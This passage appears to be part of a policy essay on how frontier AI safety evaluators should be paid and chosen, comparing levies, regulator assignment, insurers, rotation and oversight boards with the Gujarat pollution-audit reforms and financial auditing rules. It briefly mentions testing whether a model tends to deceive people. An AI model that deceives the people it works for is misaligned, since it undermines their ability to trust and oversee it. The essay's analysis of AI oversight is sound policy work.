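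Gujarat's regulator reformed its audit system in 2015. It now requires random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and checks on their accuracy, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network. 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the regulator also accepted the advice to pay auditors a predetermined fee.

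### The options

Few other systems have tried anything similar. Raji and colleagues compared 13 American audit systems, from organic food labels to nursing homes, and found none in which someone other than the audited party chose and paid private auditors. In nine, the audited party chose and paid the auditor. In the other four, a regulator did, and the auditor was itself a public body.

| Option | Who pays | Who chooses | What it cures | New conflict |
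|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy-funded pool | All developers | Whoever the rules name | Fear of losing one developer's fee | The pool shrinks if the industry does |
| Assignment by a regulator | The developer or a pool | The regulator | Opinion shopping and hope of being rehired | The evaluator may try to please the regulator |
| Payment by insurers | The insurer | The insurer | The developer's control of the fee | The insurer cares only about losses it covers |
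| Payment by customers | Customers | Customers | The developer's control of the fee | Customers may overlook harm to outsiders |
| Government evaluator | Taxpayers | The government | Fees and opinion shopping | The government may want its own industry to win |
| Mandatory rotation | The developer | The developer, for a limited time | Long familiarity | An evaluator about to leave may court its next client |
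| Ban on consulting | The developer | The developer | Evaluators assessing their own advice | The evaluator depends more on its audit fees |
| Limit on income from one client | The developer | The developer | Dependence on that client | The evaluator needs more clients, and leniency may attract them |
| Independent client committee | The developer | Independent directors | Pressure from managers | The directors still serve the developer |
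| Oversight board | The developer | The developer | Bad audits that nobody notices | Evaluators may work to satisfy the board's checklist |

### A levy and an assigned evaluator

Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government money, and Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy might support many more evaluators. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, gives a figure to try this on. A levy of 0.1 percent would raise

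0.001 × $70 billion = $70 million a year

That is about what METR raised in commitments over six months, and it would cover most of the £66 million a year that Britain's AI Security Institute receives. A levy on what OpenAI actually earned last year would raise less, because recurring revenue projects recent sales over a full year. A smaller developer with revenue of $500 million, the threshold in the Illinois law, would pay $500,000. That might buy the most basic kind of audit but not the next level up, so large developers would have to subsidise small ones.

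A levy on developers' revenue, pooled to pay evaluators, makes evaluators depend on the industry instead of on one company. If one developer supplied half the pool and a critical report cost it a fifth of its revenue, the pool would still lose a tenth of its income. Basing the levy on revenue from several past years would reduce the immediate loss. Who controls the money matters more. If developers ran the pool, they might cut the grant of an evaluator that had embarrassed several of them, and if the pool were voluntary, a developer could threaten to leave.

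A pool also doesn't prevent opinion shopping if the developer can still pick the evaluator. The United States came close to addressing that problem for credit ratings in 2010, when the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new mortgage-backed and similar securities. Section 939F of the final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the idea and set up such a system if it judged one necessary. The SEC's staff reported in 2012, and the Commission held a public discussion the next year, but it never adopted a system. Critics had objected that an agency sure of its share of the work would have less reason to do it well. Gujarat's accuracy pay is one answer to that objection, although accuracy takes longer to check for ratings, since a regulator can verify a smoke reading within days but may wait years to see whether a bond defaults.

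A milder remedy is for the developer to pay the evaluator before the result is known. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that an agency would earn something even if the issuer disliked its rating.

Assigning auditors would be harder for frontier AI than for factories. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were working at the plants, and more wanted to join the new scheme than it needed. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo had 15 to 20. A regulator also could not send Apollo, which specialises in deception, to do SecureBio's biology tests, so it would have to draw from a separate list for each subject. Some lists might have only two names, but assigning one of the two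 would still stop the developer from always choosing the more lenient auditor.

Short release schedules are a reason to assign evaluators early. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's business. A regulator could assign an evaluator to Calder for three years, long before Calder trained Heron. Calder could then vet the evaluator's staff and set up secure access in advance. To protect its secrets, Calder might be allowed to object for specific reasons, such as a tester having recently worked for a rival, but not to choose the replacement. The fee would also have to be fixed, because an assigned evaluator whose approval Calder needed could otherwise charge almost anything.

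### Insurers, customers and governments

An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants to know how likely they are, so Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals for auditing services", meaning natural employers of auditors. They want governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from policies, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for those risks. Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the question.

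An insurer's financial interest in preventing losses stops at the policy limit, as a certifier's does at its liability cap. In a hypothetical case, a $2 million test would lower the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.10 to 0.05 percent. The test would be worth $5 million to society but only $250,000 to an insurer that would pay at most $500 million, so the insurer would not buy it. Insurers are better placed to fund tests for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from faulty code or leaked customer data. They may also treat the findings as a trade secret, because a competitor could use them to set its prices.

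Large customers, such as hospitals and banks, could pay for tests of the uses they care about. But these customers have no reason to spend much on a risk that falls mainly on strangers, and each would benefit from tests that another paid for. A group of customers could share the cost, but it would still need the developer's permission to see anything secret. Customers can also have biases, as the investors who paid for bond ratings did.

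A government institute charges developers no fees and is used to handling secrets. Britain's has more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has much less money. But a government may also be promoting its national AI companies or buying their models for its army, and it can withhold awkward findings. Brundage and colleagues report that governments seldom publish much about their assessments, though Britain is a partial exception.

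Public funding does not guarantee a good test. Raji and colleagues point to the US standards institute, NIST, which regularly tested facial recognition systems but for years did not measure how accuracy differed between demographic groups. It began to do so after outside researchers exposed the problem. An official evaluator therefore works better if independent ones can examine the same systems.

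### Rotation, consulting and limits on fees

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse, requires the partner in charge of a public company's audit to step down after five years. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of rotating accounting firms too, but Congress did not require it. In the EU, Regulation 537/2014 generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years, although a country can allow up to twenty if the company puts the work out to tender. Langenbucher notes that the EU also imposed some rotation on credit rating agencies in 2013.

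The evidence for rotating auditors is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found few benefits from changing the audit partner, though companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change, which suggests that new partners catch past errors. But a new partner also has to learn the company's business. Gujarat's ordinary audit system already limited a firm to three years at one plant, and its auditors still filed false reports, perhaps because a reputation for leniency would win them work at the next plant.

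With so few AI evaluators, forced rotation could replace a team that understands a developer's systems with one that doesn't, just before a release. Evaluators would also take knowledge of one developer's secrets to its rivals. Changing the lead evaluator every few years while keeping the same organisation would lose less of the team's understanding. A developer could also bring in a second evaluator for one part of the work, to get a new perspective without starting over.

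Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on selling consulting to audit clients may matter less because it removes fees auditors already receive than because it removes the prospect of future sales. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors did worse work for clients that seemed willing to buy other services later. In another study, car emissions testers with more to sell to motorists passed more cars that should have failed. A third study found no such effect on experts' reports about takeover targets. If the prospect of future sales does bias auditors, a ban should continue for some time after the audit ends.

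A strict ban on evaluators selling consulting services to the developers they audit could deprive developers of expert help, because the people who can break a safeguard are often the people who know how to fix it. As a compromise, the evaluator could explain exactly how the model failed but leave the developer to design the repair. The evaluator could then test the repair without judging its own work.

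Limits on income from a single client work badly when there are few clients. Under the EU's audit rules, an auditor that gets more than 15 percent of its fees from one company it audits for three years running must discuss the threat to its independence with the company's audit committee, which can eventually end the arrangement. An AI evaluator that earned all its income in equal parts from the six companies that signed the White House Accord would get almost 17 percent from each, which exceeds the limit. A large accounting firm could easily stay below it, so the rule would favour firms with less experience of AI. Requiring evaluators to publish each developer's share of their income would be more practical.

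### A committee that hires and a board that inspects

Sarbanes-Oxley made an audit committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. Langenbucher proposes a similar committee for AI, with members who can follow both the legal and technical arguments. She observes that few companies have a board committee devoted to AI, although some have given the task to an existing one. Meta, for example, uses its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee.

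Developers could adopt this quickly, without a new law or sending secrets outside the company. The committee could pick Heron's evaluator, receive the full report before Calder's managers, and settle arguments about redactions. But Enron's audit committee did not stop Andersen from checking its own work. Directors who want the company to succeed may dislike a delayed release as much as its managers do.

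An oversight board checks the auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Raji and colleagues describe a study that found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those, mostly abroad, that it could not. The two groups operated in different countries, so inspection may not explain the whole difference. Even with inspections, audit regulators around the world still find a high rate of deficiencies.

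Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit whose standards would need government approval, and it could take away an evaluator's accreditation. Such a board could borrow Gujarat's repeat checks. If it rechecked one assessment in five at random, an evaluator that did five assessments in a year would face at least one check with a probability of

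1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The board would need a saved copy of the model the evaluator tested, along with the requests and the replies. Repeating 300 biology requests is easy, and rereading the replies would have exposed the false count in Calder's first test of Heron. A finding that a model tends to deceive people is harder to check, because a second evaluator might reasonably design a different test.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. A board could have a developer hide a known flaw in a test copy of a model, then base part of the evaluators' pay on whether they found it. The board would have to vary the flaws, or evaluators would learn to look only for the usual ones.

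The board would have to protect several developers' secrets held in one place and compete with evaluators and developers for the same few hundred specialists. Its inspections would mostly come after a release, so they might improve the next audit without correcting the current one.

### Choosing a combination

Raji and colleagues see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. They also want an oversight board that could require rotation, punish auditors and ban consulting. They cite the Gujarat experiment as evidence on payment and describe its pool as government-distributed money, but the money was raised through the study, so nobody has yet tested whether auditors stay independent when a levy or a ministry pays them for years.

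Brundage and colleagues are more cautious. They give particular attention to payment by insurers or regulators but recommend research instead of any single payment model, because there is so little evidence. In the meantime, they want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard contract terms that make opinion shopping harder and a waiting period for people who move between evaluators and developers in either direction.

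Their caution about payment is reasonable, but it is a weaker argument for letting developers keep choosing their evaluators. Nearly all the arrangements that have produced lenient reports let the audited firm choose its auditor, and the one experiment that removed that choice produced much more honest reports. An early version for AI could combine a levy, a fixed fee, assignment for several years and random rechecks. None of these would give an evaluator more time with the model or the right to publish. Unless the same rules set minimum terms for access and publication, Calder could still allow an assigned evaluator six days and redact the result.

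There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment on them, but a single developer releases several models a year, and each model needs many tests. For each test, a coin toss could decide whether the developer or a regulator picks the evaluator, and a third party could recheck a sample of tests from each group. After a year or two, the rechecks would show whether the evaluators the developer picked missed more problems than those the regulator picked.
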